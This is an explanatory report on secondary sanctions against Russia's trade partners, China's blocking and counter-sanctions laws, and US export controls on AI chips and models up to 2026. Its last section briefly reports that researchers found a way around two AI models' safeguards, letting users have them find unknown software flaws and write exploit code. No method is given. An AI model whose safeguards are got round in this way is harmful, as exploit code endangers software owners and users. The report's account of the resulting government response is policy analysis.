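Over Russia, the United States tried to influence countries that had refused to join its sanctions, whereas the Netherlands and Japan already agreed with part of what Washington wanted when they restricted chipmaking machines. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China sold Russia goods that Western companies no longer would, and India and China bought its oil at a discount. From December 2023 the United States threatened these countries' banks with penalties, and in 2025 it turned to the oil buyers.

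### The order of December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury punish foreign banks for helping to supply Russia's arms industry. The Treasury could close or restrict a bank's correspondent accounts, as under the Iran law of 2010, or freeze its property in the United States. *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, explains that the order targets conduct wholly outside the United States. The order also covers indirect help, such as services to a customer who deals with the arms industry.

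A bank risked punishment for handling a significant transaction for a company that Washington had blacklisted for its part in the arms industry. It also risked punishment for helping anyone sell Russia certain goods, such as machine tools or bearings, even if no blacklisted company was involved. The Iran law had applied only to banks that acted knowingly, but according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the new order also covered those that acted unknowingly. A Turkish bank could therefore lose its dollar accounts over a payment for bearings that its customer had described as furniture parts.

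The first version covered about 1,200 blacklisted names, according to the payments writer Koning (2024). Foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under American sanctions. In June 2024 the U.S. Treasury (2024) extended the threat to dealings with anyone whose property it had frozen under its main Russia order, including the large banks Sberbank and VTB. After that, a Turkish bank, for example, risked penalties if it accepted money from Sberbank for a shipment of shoes.

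### How the banks reacted

Banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began to delay or refuse Russian payments soon after the order, according to reports cited in Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*. The Treasury had not yet punished any of them. At least two large Chinese state banks reviewed their Russian business and decided to stop serving blacklisted companies in any currency, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Mind.ua's *At least two major Chinese banks to limit work with Russia*.

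Many banks went further than the order required. OSW, a Polish research institute, found the worst payment problems among importers of cars, electronics, clothing and Indian steel. Daily Sabah reported that the order, which did not explicitly target energy, had also complicated Turkish payments for Russian crude. The United States wanted that oil to keep flowing, because a rise in petrol prices could have hurt Biden in the 2024 election.

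Turkey's exports to Russia fell by 28.3% in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). Its total exports rose slightly over the same months, so a general slump can't explain the fall. The banks may not be the only cause, because Western governments were also pressing Turkey to stop shipments of sensitive goods.

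The evidence for the Emirates is weaker. Wally Adeyemo, the US deputy treasury secretary, said less money was moving between Russia and the Emirates, Turkey and Kazakhstan, according to bne IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success* (2024). He was relying partly on financial institutions' reports, which outsiders could not check, and he had a reason to say the sanctions were working.

The effect on China's total trade with Russia was small. Chinese exports to Russia were 15.7% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, Newsweek reported, but China's exports to all countries also fell by 7.5% that month. By the summer, Russia's imports from China for the year to date were only about 1% lower than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024).

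These are all before-and-after comparisons. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) has a better comparison group, although its data end in the month Biden signed the order. It uses customs records of Turkish firms' monthly exports from January 2021 to compare sales to Russia with sales to the rest of the world. After the invasion, exports to Russia rose about 33% relative to other exports, and over 8,000 Turkish firms began selling there.

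Turkish firms in which a European or American company owned at least 10% did not join the boom. They gave up about $230 million a year in sales to Russia, an effect equivalent to a tariff of up to 42%. Corsetti and colleagues attribute this to fear of secondary sanctions and of reputational damage, but do not claim to separate the two. Either way, Western ties were already substantially reducing these firms' sales to Russia before the United States had threatened any Turkish bank under the new order.

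### Banks with little to lose

Suppose two Chinese banks could each earn $5 million a year from Russian payments. The larger one makes $2 billion a year from business that needs dollars, so it should refuse the payments if the chance of losing its dollar accounts is above 0.25%. The other, a rural bank near the Russian border, makes only $1 million a year from such business, so it should keep its Russian customers even if it is certain to lose its dollar accounts.

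Russian trade duly moved towards banks of this kind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes payments for Russian and Iranian oil through regional banks, intermediaries and shell companies. A Russian importer that owes a Chinese factory 10 million yuan might use an intermediary like this:

1. The importer pays an agent in Moscow in roubles, plus a commission.
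2. The agent's partner, a trading company in Hong Kong, pays the factory 10 million yuan.
3. The factory's bank sees a payment from Hong Kong and may never learn that the customer is Russian.

Russian banks also used netting, which cancels payments in one direction against payments in the other, as INSTEX did for European trade with Iran. Reuters reported in April 2025 that large Russian banks had set up a netting system called the China Track for trade with China. A trade imbalance limited INSTEX, but the imbalance between Russia and China is much smaller. In 2024 China bought about $129 billion of goods from Russia and sold it about $115 billion.

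Another workaround used the Chinese payment app Alipay. VTB, a Russian bank under American sanctions and cut off from SWIFT, advertised daily transfers of up to a million roubles (roughly $10,000) to Alipay accounts, according to Deccan Herald's *Why Haven't Sanctions Stopped Russia*.

Paying in renminbi and other non-Western currencies weakened the effect of financial sanctions on Russia's trade with non-Western countries, according to Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*. They studied individual Russian trade transactions after the European Union cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT in March 2022, and found that EU exports to Russia fell by 24%, while Chinese exports fell by less than 5%. But paying in renminbi does not protect a large Chinese bank from the threat of December 2023, because the bank still needs dollars for its other customers.

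Western governments eventually punished some small banks. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, and that July the European Union banned transactions with two rural banks in north-eastern China. The Union had long objected to American penalties on third countries, but the war has pushed it towards similar measures, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. Such penalties close one route at a time, and Russian importers can look for another small bank. Cutting off a large Chinese bank would damage Russia's trade much more, but it would also disrupt payments for goods Americans buy from China.

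### Trade that stopped and trade that moved

Direct Western sales of sanctioned products to Russia fell much more than Russia's total imports of them. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compares Russia's imports of products that Western governments had banned from sale to Russia with its imports of products they had not. Once a country had banned a product, Russia's imports of it from that country fell by 55%. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all countries fell by only 27% through 2023, because other suppliers and indirect routes replaced part of the loss.

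Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues used trademarks in *Decision to leave* to separate the two kinds of replacement. For every $100 of Western industrial and dual-use goods that Russia lost, it bought an additional $23 to $39 of goods under brands from neutral countries and an additional $20 of Western-branded goods from intermediaries in those countries. Russia did not replace the remaining $41 to $57.

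The replacements were also expensive. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola 2026) reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose by 40% to 60% more than those of other products, and that prices of such goods from Central Asia doubled. Russian firms often found the replacements worse, too.

Most of this evidence concerns the Western export bans of 2022 rather than the threat to banks. The Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Weekly Review 27/2024* (2024) used export records from 97 countries and found that Russia imported less of many goods useful to its army in the months after the threat. Total Chinese exports to Russia hardly changed over the same months, so the threat may have worked best on the goods that Washington cared about most. But traders can hide shipments from these records by declaring that the goods will stay in Kyrgyzstan, so the true fall was probably smaller.

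### A discount on oil

The United States initially wanted other countries to keep buying Russian oil, as long as they paid little for it. In December 2022, the European Union banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude and joined the G7 countries in capping the price at $60 a barrel. Western companies could ship or insure Russian oil for other buyers only if it sold at or below the cap.

The cap did not bind Indian refiners directly, so one could legally pay $65 a barrel if the cargo used a tanker and an insurer from outside the coalition. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" for such sales, and Simola reports that most Russian crude exports now travel on those ships or on ships under sanctions. Russian oil still sold for $14 less on average than the main North Sea price between 2023 and 2025, partly because the voyage to India was longer and partly because China and India, which together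 bought nearly 60% of Russia's oil exports, could bargain hard.

India bought almost no Russian crude before the war. In 2025 it bought about 1.7 million barrels a day, so a discount of $14 a barrel would have been worth about $8.7 billion a year, minus the extra cost of shipping.

### Tariffs and sanctions on the same oil

On 6 August 2025 President Trump ordered an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. Fetaverse's *Addressing Threats to the United States*, a summary of the order, notes that the tariff went beyond the existing ban on American imports of Russian oil. It took effect on 27 August and raised the rate on many Indian goods to 50%. China bought more Russian oil than India but faced no such tariff. In April 2025 China had shown that it could restrict exports of rare earths, which American factories need.

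On 22 October the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which together supplied about half of Russia's crude exports. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil*, buyers had until 21 November to finish their business, and a foreign bank that handled a significant payment to either company after that date could lose its access to the American financial system.

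Ship-tracking data give roughly these figures for India's imports of Russian crude:

| Period | Million barrels a day | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 0.1 | Before the invasion |
| First half of 2025 | 1.7 | Price cap in force |
| September and October 2025 | 1.6 | Extra tariff in force |
| November 2025 | 1.8 | Refiners buying before the deadline |
| December 2025 | 1.2 | Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil in force |
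| January 2026 | 1.1 | The same |

The tariff hardly affected the oil trade because it hurt Indian exporters of clothes, shrimp and jewellery, while the refiners kept their discount on Russian oil. The Indian government could have ordered the refiners to stop buying Russian oil, but then it would have appeared to give in to Trump.

The sanctions threatened the refiners and their banks directly. Reliance, which sells fuel and borrows abroad, had a contract for up to 500,000 barrels a day from Rosneft. It stopped bringing Russian crude into its export refinery on 20 November. Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by Rosneft, kept buying. The European Union had already sanctioned Nayara in July, so it had less Western business left to protect. India's state refiners looked for Russian sellers not under sanctions. Simola considers this preliminary evidence that the measures reduced Russia's export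 volumes as well as its prices.

The United States made exceptions for some allies. It gave Hungary a one-year exemption from sanctions on Russian energy after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán visited Trump in November 2025, and it licensed dealings with Rosneft's German subsidiaries, which help supply Berlin with fuel.

In February 2026 Trump announced a trade deal with India and removed the extra tariff. The American order stated that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. Indian officials avoided confirming this and said India would buy energy according to its needs. Imports had already fallen by about a third before the deal, so it is hard to give the tariff much credit.

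Two weeks later, on 20 February, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff does not authorise tariffs. The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil rest on the same law, but the ruling did not affect them because the law expressly lets a president freeze foreign property. In March the war with Iran cut oil shipments from the Persian Gulf. The Treasury allowed Indian refiners to buy Russian cargoes already at sea for 30 days, and India's purchases rose again. In late 2026 Washington can still threaten the refiners' banks, but it needs a different law to put tariffs on a country's goods for buying Russian oil.

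### One missile, two buyers

The United States had already penalised Turkey, but not India, for buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system. A 2017 law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on anyone who makes a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry.

Turkey received its first missiles in July 2019. The United States then removed it from the F-35 fighter programme, arguing that Russia could use the system to learn about the aircraft. In December 2020, with Congress about to require penalties, the Trump administration sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency and barred it from new American export licences. India signed a contract worth about $5.4 billion in October 2018 and began to receive the system in late 2021. The United States neither penalised India nor formally granted it a waiver.

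Turkey's missile purchase was more dangerous to the United States than India's, because Turkey belonged to NATO and was about to receive F-35s. But the United States probably treated India differently mainly because of China. American officials wanted India as a partner against China, and India had relied on Russian weapons for decades and could not replace them quickly. Neither buyer gave up the missiles. The Philippines, with much less at stake, cancelled an order for 16 Russian helicopters in 2022 because officials feared sanctions under the same law.

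### Why some gave in

A firm's need for dollars and Western customers predicted its behaviour better than its government's policy did. China's government objected to the American sanctions, but its largest state banks turned Russian customers away. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, likewise found that firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more, although domestic firms overall sold Russia more of the sanctioned products.

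Governments protected the trade that mattered most to them. Banking sources told Reuters, according to The Moscow Times, that payments in "priority areas" still worked smoothly in 2024 and that Russian oil and grain exporters had no trouble getting paid. Smaller businesses and sellers of consumer goods had most of the problems. A country can protect an important trade by reserving a few banks for it and letting the others comply with US sanctions.

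That arrangement is safe only while Washington is unwilling to punish the whole country. A bank has to guess how likely it is to lose its dollar accounts, and it can't bargain with the Treasury on equal terms as the Indian and Chinese governments can. Both governments had something the United States wanted, which limited what Washington would do to them even when US law allowed or required more.

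Washington could also have offered India and China more. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models a third country that can side with the sanctioning state, side with the target or act alone. The model fits the data on Russian crude best if India and China cooperated with Russia. Morgan and Xia estimate that the sanctions could have been about 70% more effective if the two countries had acted alone, or if the sanctioning states had made them a better offer. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how the three sides bargain. In some versions, the sanctioning state does best to let the target win over the third country, because the target has to pay for that support. Russia paid in this way when it sold oil to Indian refiners at a discount, which left it less money for the war.

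## China's blocking laws and its own controls abroad, 2021 to 2026

China's blocking rules date from January 2021, but they forbid nothing until the Commerce Ministry issues an order, and it issued its first in May 2026. China's largest state banks therefore did not break the rules when they turned away Russian customers in 2024. By May 2026, China had also begun to apply its own export controls to goods in other countries, and a Japanese-owned shipping company had lost a lawsuit in Shanghai for following American ones.

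### The two instruments of 2021

The blocking rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. A typical victim would be a Chinese refinery that loses its bank because it bought Iranian oil. MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), the Commerce Ministry's English text, sets out the procedure:

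1. The company reports the restriction to the ministry within 30 days.
2. A group of government departments assesses whether the foreign measure violates international law and how it affects China and its companies. The group can also consider any other factor it thinks relevant.
3. If the group finds the measure unjustified, the ministry can issue a prohibition order against obeying it. The group can suspend or withdraw the order later.
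4. A company that can't afford to defy the foreign measure can apply for an exemption. The ministry has 30 days to answer.
5. A Chinese company that suffers because someone obeyed the measure can sue them in a Chinese court, unless they had an exemption.

The ministry can also fine a company that disobeys, but the rules set no amount. Unlike the European statute, they explicitly allow the government to support companies that lose heavily by defying foreign sanctions.

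The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2021, applies even when no third country is involved. Its triggers include any "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations, as quoted in Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021). The government can refuse visas to those who help to make or carry out such measures, freeze their property and ban business with them. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out the measures and lets the Chinese victim sue. A court can apply that article before any ministry acts.

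| | EU blocking statute | Chinese blocking rules | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A foreign law named in the annex | A ministry order against a particular measure | Any "discriminatory" measure against Chinese people or companies |
| Discretion | Little, once the annex names the law | Almost complete | Wide for the government, but victims can sue without it |
| Penalty | Varies by country; up to €500,000 in Germany | A warning or a fine of unstated size, plus damages | Frozen property and bans on trade and entry, plus damages |

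The annex to the EU's blocking statute lists the foreign laws that European companies may not obey, while companies in China have to guess what officials or judges will call discriminatory and how large a fine might be. This vagueness may be useful to Beijing, since vague words like "significant" in American sanctions law also frighten companies.

In March 2025 the government added 22 articles of rules for implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. They let officials seize more kinds of property, according to Global Times' *China unveils regulation on implementing anti-foreign sanctions law*. Mondaq reports that they also encourage law firms to represent Chinese plaintiffs. This suggests that the government wanted private companies to do some of the enforcement.

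### A ship in Nanjing and cameras in Panama

The first known lawsuit under Article 12 had begun the previous autumn. A Chinese marine engineering company finished work on a European customer's ship on 7 June 2024, and five days later the United States sanctioned the company. The customer withheld the last $11.86 million of the roughly $19.45 million price, according to the People's Court Case Database's *某海洋工程公司与S设备公司侵权责任纠纷案* (2025). The ship was still in China, so a court in Nanjing seized it.

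The contract sent disputes to private arbitration at the London Court of International Arbitration. Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China's Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework* explains that the Nanjing court took the case anyway by treating it as a tort, a wrong that does not depend on the contract. The customer then obtained an American licence to pay, and the two sides settled 39 days after the suit began, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*. The Austrian bank BAWAG had got out of similar trouble in 2007 by asking Washington for permission. The Nanjing court had more leverage over the customer than Austria had over the bank, because it was holding the customer's ship.

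The Shanghai case went to judgment. In October 2022 Ocean Network Express, a Singapore carrier owned by three Japanese shipping lines, agreed to ship surveillance equipment to Panama for the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer on the American Entity List. When the carrier asked who would use the equipment, the subsidiary said only that some of it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua. In June 2023 the carrier shipped everything back to Shanghai.

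The contract chose Singapore law and let the carrier return cargo that created risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the court awarded the subsidiary the full value of the goods anyway, because the parties could not contract out of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The court applied that law even though neither the Hong Kong company nor the Singapore carrier was from mainland China. In June 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model for other courts.

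The carrier may have been doing more than US export controls required. Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (2026) notes that an Entity List entry does not prohibit all dealings with a company. The two destinations, which the customer had refused to explain, were a better reason for caution. Squire Patton Boggs puts the damages at 4.99 million yuan (roughly $700,000), which is small for one of the world's largest container lines, so one such judgment is unlikely to change its policy. The cost would add up, though, if every Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List brought the same claim.

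The defendants in two pending cases have much less choice. In early 2026 the Chinese company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the banks had stopped an oil payment to a Hong Kong company that Washington later sanctioned. American primary sanctions bind the parent banks, so if Haiyue wins, they can pay damages or withdraw from China, but they can't promise to let such payments through in future.

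The Chinese chip company Wingtech is claiming about 8 billion yuan from its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia, and some of its executives. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, and an Amsterdam court placed most of Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. Nexperia obeyed, as Dutch law required. China had already responded more directly in October 2025 by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which alarmed European carmakers. In November the Dutch minister suspended the government's order, citing progress in talks with Beijing. Wingtech has still not regained control, because the court's decision was separate.

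### The first prohibition order

Between March 2025 and April 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. The last and largest, Hengli, can process about 400,000 barrels a day and denies any trade with Iran. On 2 May 2026, eight days after Hengli was sanctioned, China's Commerce Ministry ordered that the sanctions on all five "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). The order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, regardless of their head offices' policies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

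China's financial regulator had apparently just told the largest banks to do nearly the opposite. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026), the regulator orally advised them before 1 May to pause new yuan loans to the same five refineries. Reuters could not verify this, but it would fit past practice. China has often let its biggest banks comply quietly with American sanctions, and The Edge Singapore describes how it sent Iranian business through Bank of Kunlun to protect those banks.

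The refiners did not rely on the order either. Hengli's group cut the sanctioned company's stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100% to 5%. S&P Global reported that other independent refiners set up new companies and separate bank accounts in case Washington sanctioned them too. Some of these precautions were probably for the benefit of foreign suppliers, whom the order did not bind.

The order may have been partly a bargaining move. The ministry issued it shortly before President Trump visited China, and after the visit Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries. In November 2026 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over business with Cuba, the kind of third-country trade that the blocking rules cover. The ministry responded by protesting and warning that it might take measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices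 over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

### Decree 835

On 13 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree 835, a set of regulations much broader than the 2021 rules. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the decree lets the government declare that a foreign measure is an improper use of jurisdiction abroad. No organisation or individual may then carry out the measure or help to do so, and the wording does not limit this ban to people in China.

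China can put foreigners who promote or carry out such a measure on a Malicious Entity List. It can then freeze their assets, bar them from trading or investing in China, and do the same to companies they control. Anyone who violates a prohibition order under the decree can lose access to government contracts or be banned from leaving the country, and an exit ban would worry a foreign manager in China more than a fine on their employer.

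China used the decree against the European Union within about a month. The European Commission was investigating whether subsidies gave Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage, and had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks. On 15 May, China's Justice Ministry forbade anyone to help with those demands. It did the same on 19 August for an investigation into the online retailer JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for Ceconomy, a German electronics chain, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

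Debevoise thinks the decree arguably applies outside China but finds it unclear what it would require of a company in Europe. The decree could also hurt the companies it is meant to defend. If the Commission can't get the information it wants, European law lets it decide on the facts it has, which may be less favorable to JD.com than the missing records.

### Rare earths and the American model

Decree 835 asks whether the conduct abroad has an appropriate connection with the state claiming jurisdiction. China's own export controls would have trouble passing that test. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced licence requirements for goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The rules copied the main parts of the American system:

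- **Content.** Magnets and certain other products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold is 25%.
- **Technology.** Goods made abroad with Chinese methods for refining rare earths or making magnets would need a licence even if they contained no Chinese material, as under the American foreign direct product rule.
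- **Users.** China would normally refuse licences for foreign armed forces, for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries that those companies owned by half or more. Washington had adopted a similar ownership rule ten days earlier.
- **Uses.** Officials would decide case by case on rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a €1,000 magnet to a Dutch machine builder. If the magnet contains €1 of Chinese dysprosium, the company has to apply to Beijing before shipping it to the Netherlands.

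It is not known how China would have policed that sale. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. In November China suspended the rules for a year, before most of them had taken effect, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for the same period. China kept the licence requirements it had imposed in April 2025 on exports of seven rare earths.

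The Japanese company would soon have needed more dysprosium from China, so China could have enforced its controls without inspectors in Rotterdam. TSMC depended on American suppliers in the same way when it gave up Huawei's orders. A company with a large stockpile or a supplier outside China could more easily have risked breaking the controls.

In June 2026 China used a narrower control of the same type against ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports that people in any country may no longer pass these companies Chinese-origin goods with both civilian and military uses. A Japanese trader who resells such goods to MP Materials would now be breaking Chinese law, even if nobody in China took part in the resale. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS,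 2026) notes that Decree 835 expressly affirms China's own jurisdiction abroad for the first time. China therefore now objects to how the United States uses such jurisdiction, and no longer to the practice itself.

### AI technology and AI companies

China's controls on AI have so far mainly covered sales of technology and companies. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports. A buyer then needed permission from both the Chinese and American governments to acquire TikTok's algorithm.

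Chinese regulators may still claim authority over a company that has moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. The following month China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and investment abroad. In June 2026 the State Council published new regulations on outbound investment, which also allow countermeasures against foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies.

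China has not stopped its companies from publishing model weights. If it did, foreign companies would keep the copies they already had. But Beijing could immediately cut off users of hosted Chinese models, as Washington did with Anthropic's models.

### A company under both systems

The German machine maker, which saves €4 million a year by using a Chinese open-weight model, might also sell machines in China. If it gave up the model because of an American threat, the model's developer could try to sue it under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. But the company downloaded the weights for free, so it is hard to see what the developer would have lost. The Chinese government is the greater danger. In 2025 it warned that companies following American guidance against Huawei's AI chips might be breaking that law, and it could say the same about models.

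Suppose China could shut the company out of sales worth €400 million a year to it and freeze a Chinese factory worth €1 billion. The punishment would then cost €1.4 billion in the first year. If the company left China voluntarily, it would lose only the €400 million, provided it could sell the factory at full price. Its expected costs for that year, in millions of euros, depend on how likely each government is to punish it:

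| Choice | US 2%, China 5% | US 50%, China 5% | US 50%, China 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model | 18 | 450 | 450 |
| Drop it and stay in China | 74 | 74 | 704 |
| Drop it and leave China | 404 | 404 | 404 |

Without the Chinese threat, the company would drop the model in all three cases, at a cost of €4 million. If the chance of American punishment is 2%, a chance of Chinese punishment above 1% is enough to make it keep the model. Germany would have needed to impose a fine of more than €280 million in one case out of 20 to have the same effect.

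If the American threat is serious and the Chinese one is mild, the company obeys Washington and risks punishment in China. If both are serious, it leaves China, so the blocking law drives out a foreign investor without keeping the model in use. A Japanese company that earned more in China than in the United States might leave the American market instead.

These results depend on the company being able to recover its investment. If it could sell the factory for only half its value, leaving would cost €904 million, and in the case shown in the last column, the company would do better to keep the model and defy Washington. China therefore has a reason to make leaving expensive.

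Companies have less drastic options than leaving a market. The customer in Nanjing got an American licence. Stephenson Harwood advises companies to consider licences and Chinese exemptions before refusing to perform a contract. A company could also let its Chinese subsidiary use the Chinese model and buy a different one for the rest of the group.

A company could also change AI models during a routine software update without giving a reason. Its motive would then be harder to prove than that of the Shanghai carrier, which cited American rules when it sent the cameras back.

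## American chips and models in foreign hands, 2025 and 2026

American companies design most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and make the most capable models. In 2025 and 2026, the United States changed the terms of other countries' access to both several times, to the disadvantage of some close allies.

### Three groups of countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer was headquartered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), a trade law firm, says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

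| Group | Members | AI chips | Closed model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured allies | Eighteen, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there | No licence for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India | A national cap, with exceptions | A licence, except at secure sites of companies from favoured countries |
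| Countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | About two dozen, including China and Russia | A licence, normally refused | A licence, normally refused |

The department measured chips by their "total processing performance", or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip from 2022, does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A country in the middle group could import chips with a total TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A small buyer could import chips with a total TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for much larger allowances.

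The rule also required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about what 30,000 H100s can do in 100 days at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. Open-weight models were exempt.

Some of this control followed American chips abroad, as it did under the foreign direct product rule that cut off Huawei. Under the text of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American export law also covered weights trained in other countries on controlled American chips. Suppose a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France. It could have sent the weights freely to a German company, but would have needed an American licence to send them to a Polish one. It could still have let the Polish company use the model over the internet, because the United States did not yet treat that as an export.

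The list put ten European Union members among the favoured allies and 17 in the middle group. On the day of the release, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits and that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts about 10,000 American troops, also objected. Few of the 17 were using close to 50,000 H100s at the time, so they may have minded the ranking as much as the cap. But the following month the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, twice the standard national allowance.

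Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It complained that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Industry and American allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

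The allies probably deserve only part of the credit. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule, and a new president had little reason to defend his predecessor's last-minute policy. Trump was also in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, starting a trip on which he promoted large sales of AI chips to the Saudis and the United Arab Emirates. The rule had placed both countries in the middle group.

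### Nineteen days without Fable

The next major control came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter directing Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. According to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without the safeguards, a user could have the models search for unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

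The letter relied on two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An existing export regulation lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models gave some factual support to the second ground. But the law firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country and whatever they wanted the model for.

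Treating a model as something a company could export was also new. American export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, make or use some other product, and the letter did not identify the other product. The AI Diffusion Rule had been more conventional, since it controlled weights, which are files a company can copy and send abroad.

Extending the controls to remote access was a bigger legal step. When someone in Berlin asks a model in Virginia a question, the question and the answer cross the Atlantic, but the weights stay in Virginia. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that using software on a distant server is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies had relied on that advice in building their cloud services, and the opinions were still on the Bureau's website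 in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department did not already have that authority.

Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from Americans, so its worldwide shutdown cut off American customers too. Its less powerful Claude models kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

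On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could supply the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption let a German engineer at an approved American power company use Mythos, but a power company in Germany still could not. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

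The government then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). The episode lasted 19 days.

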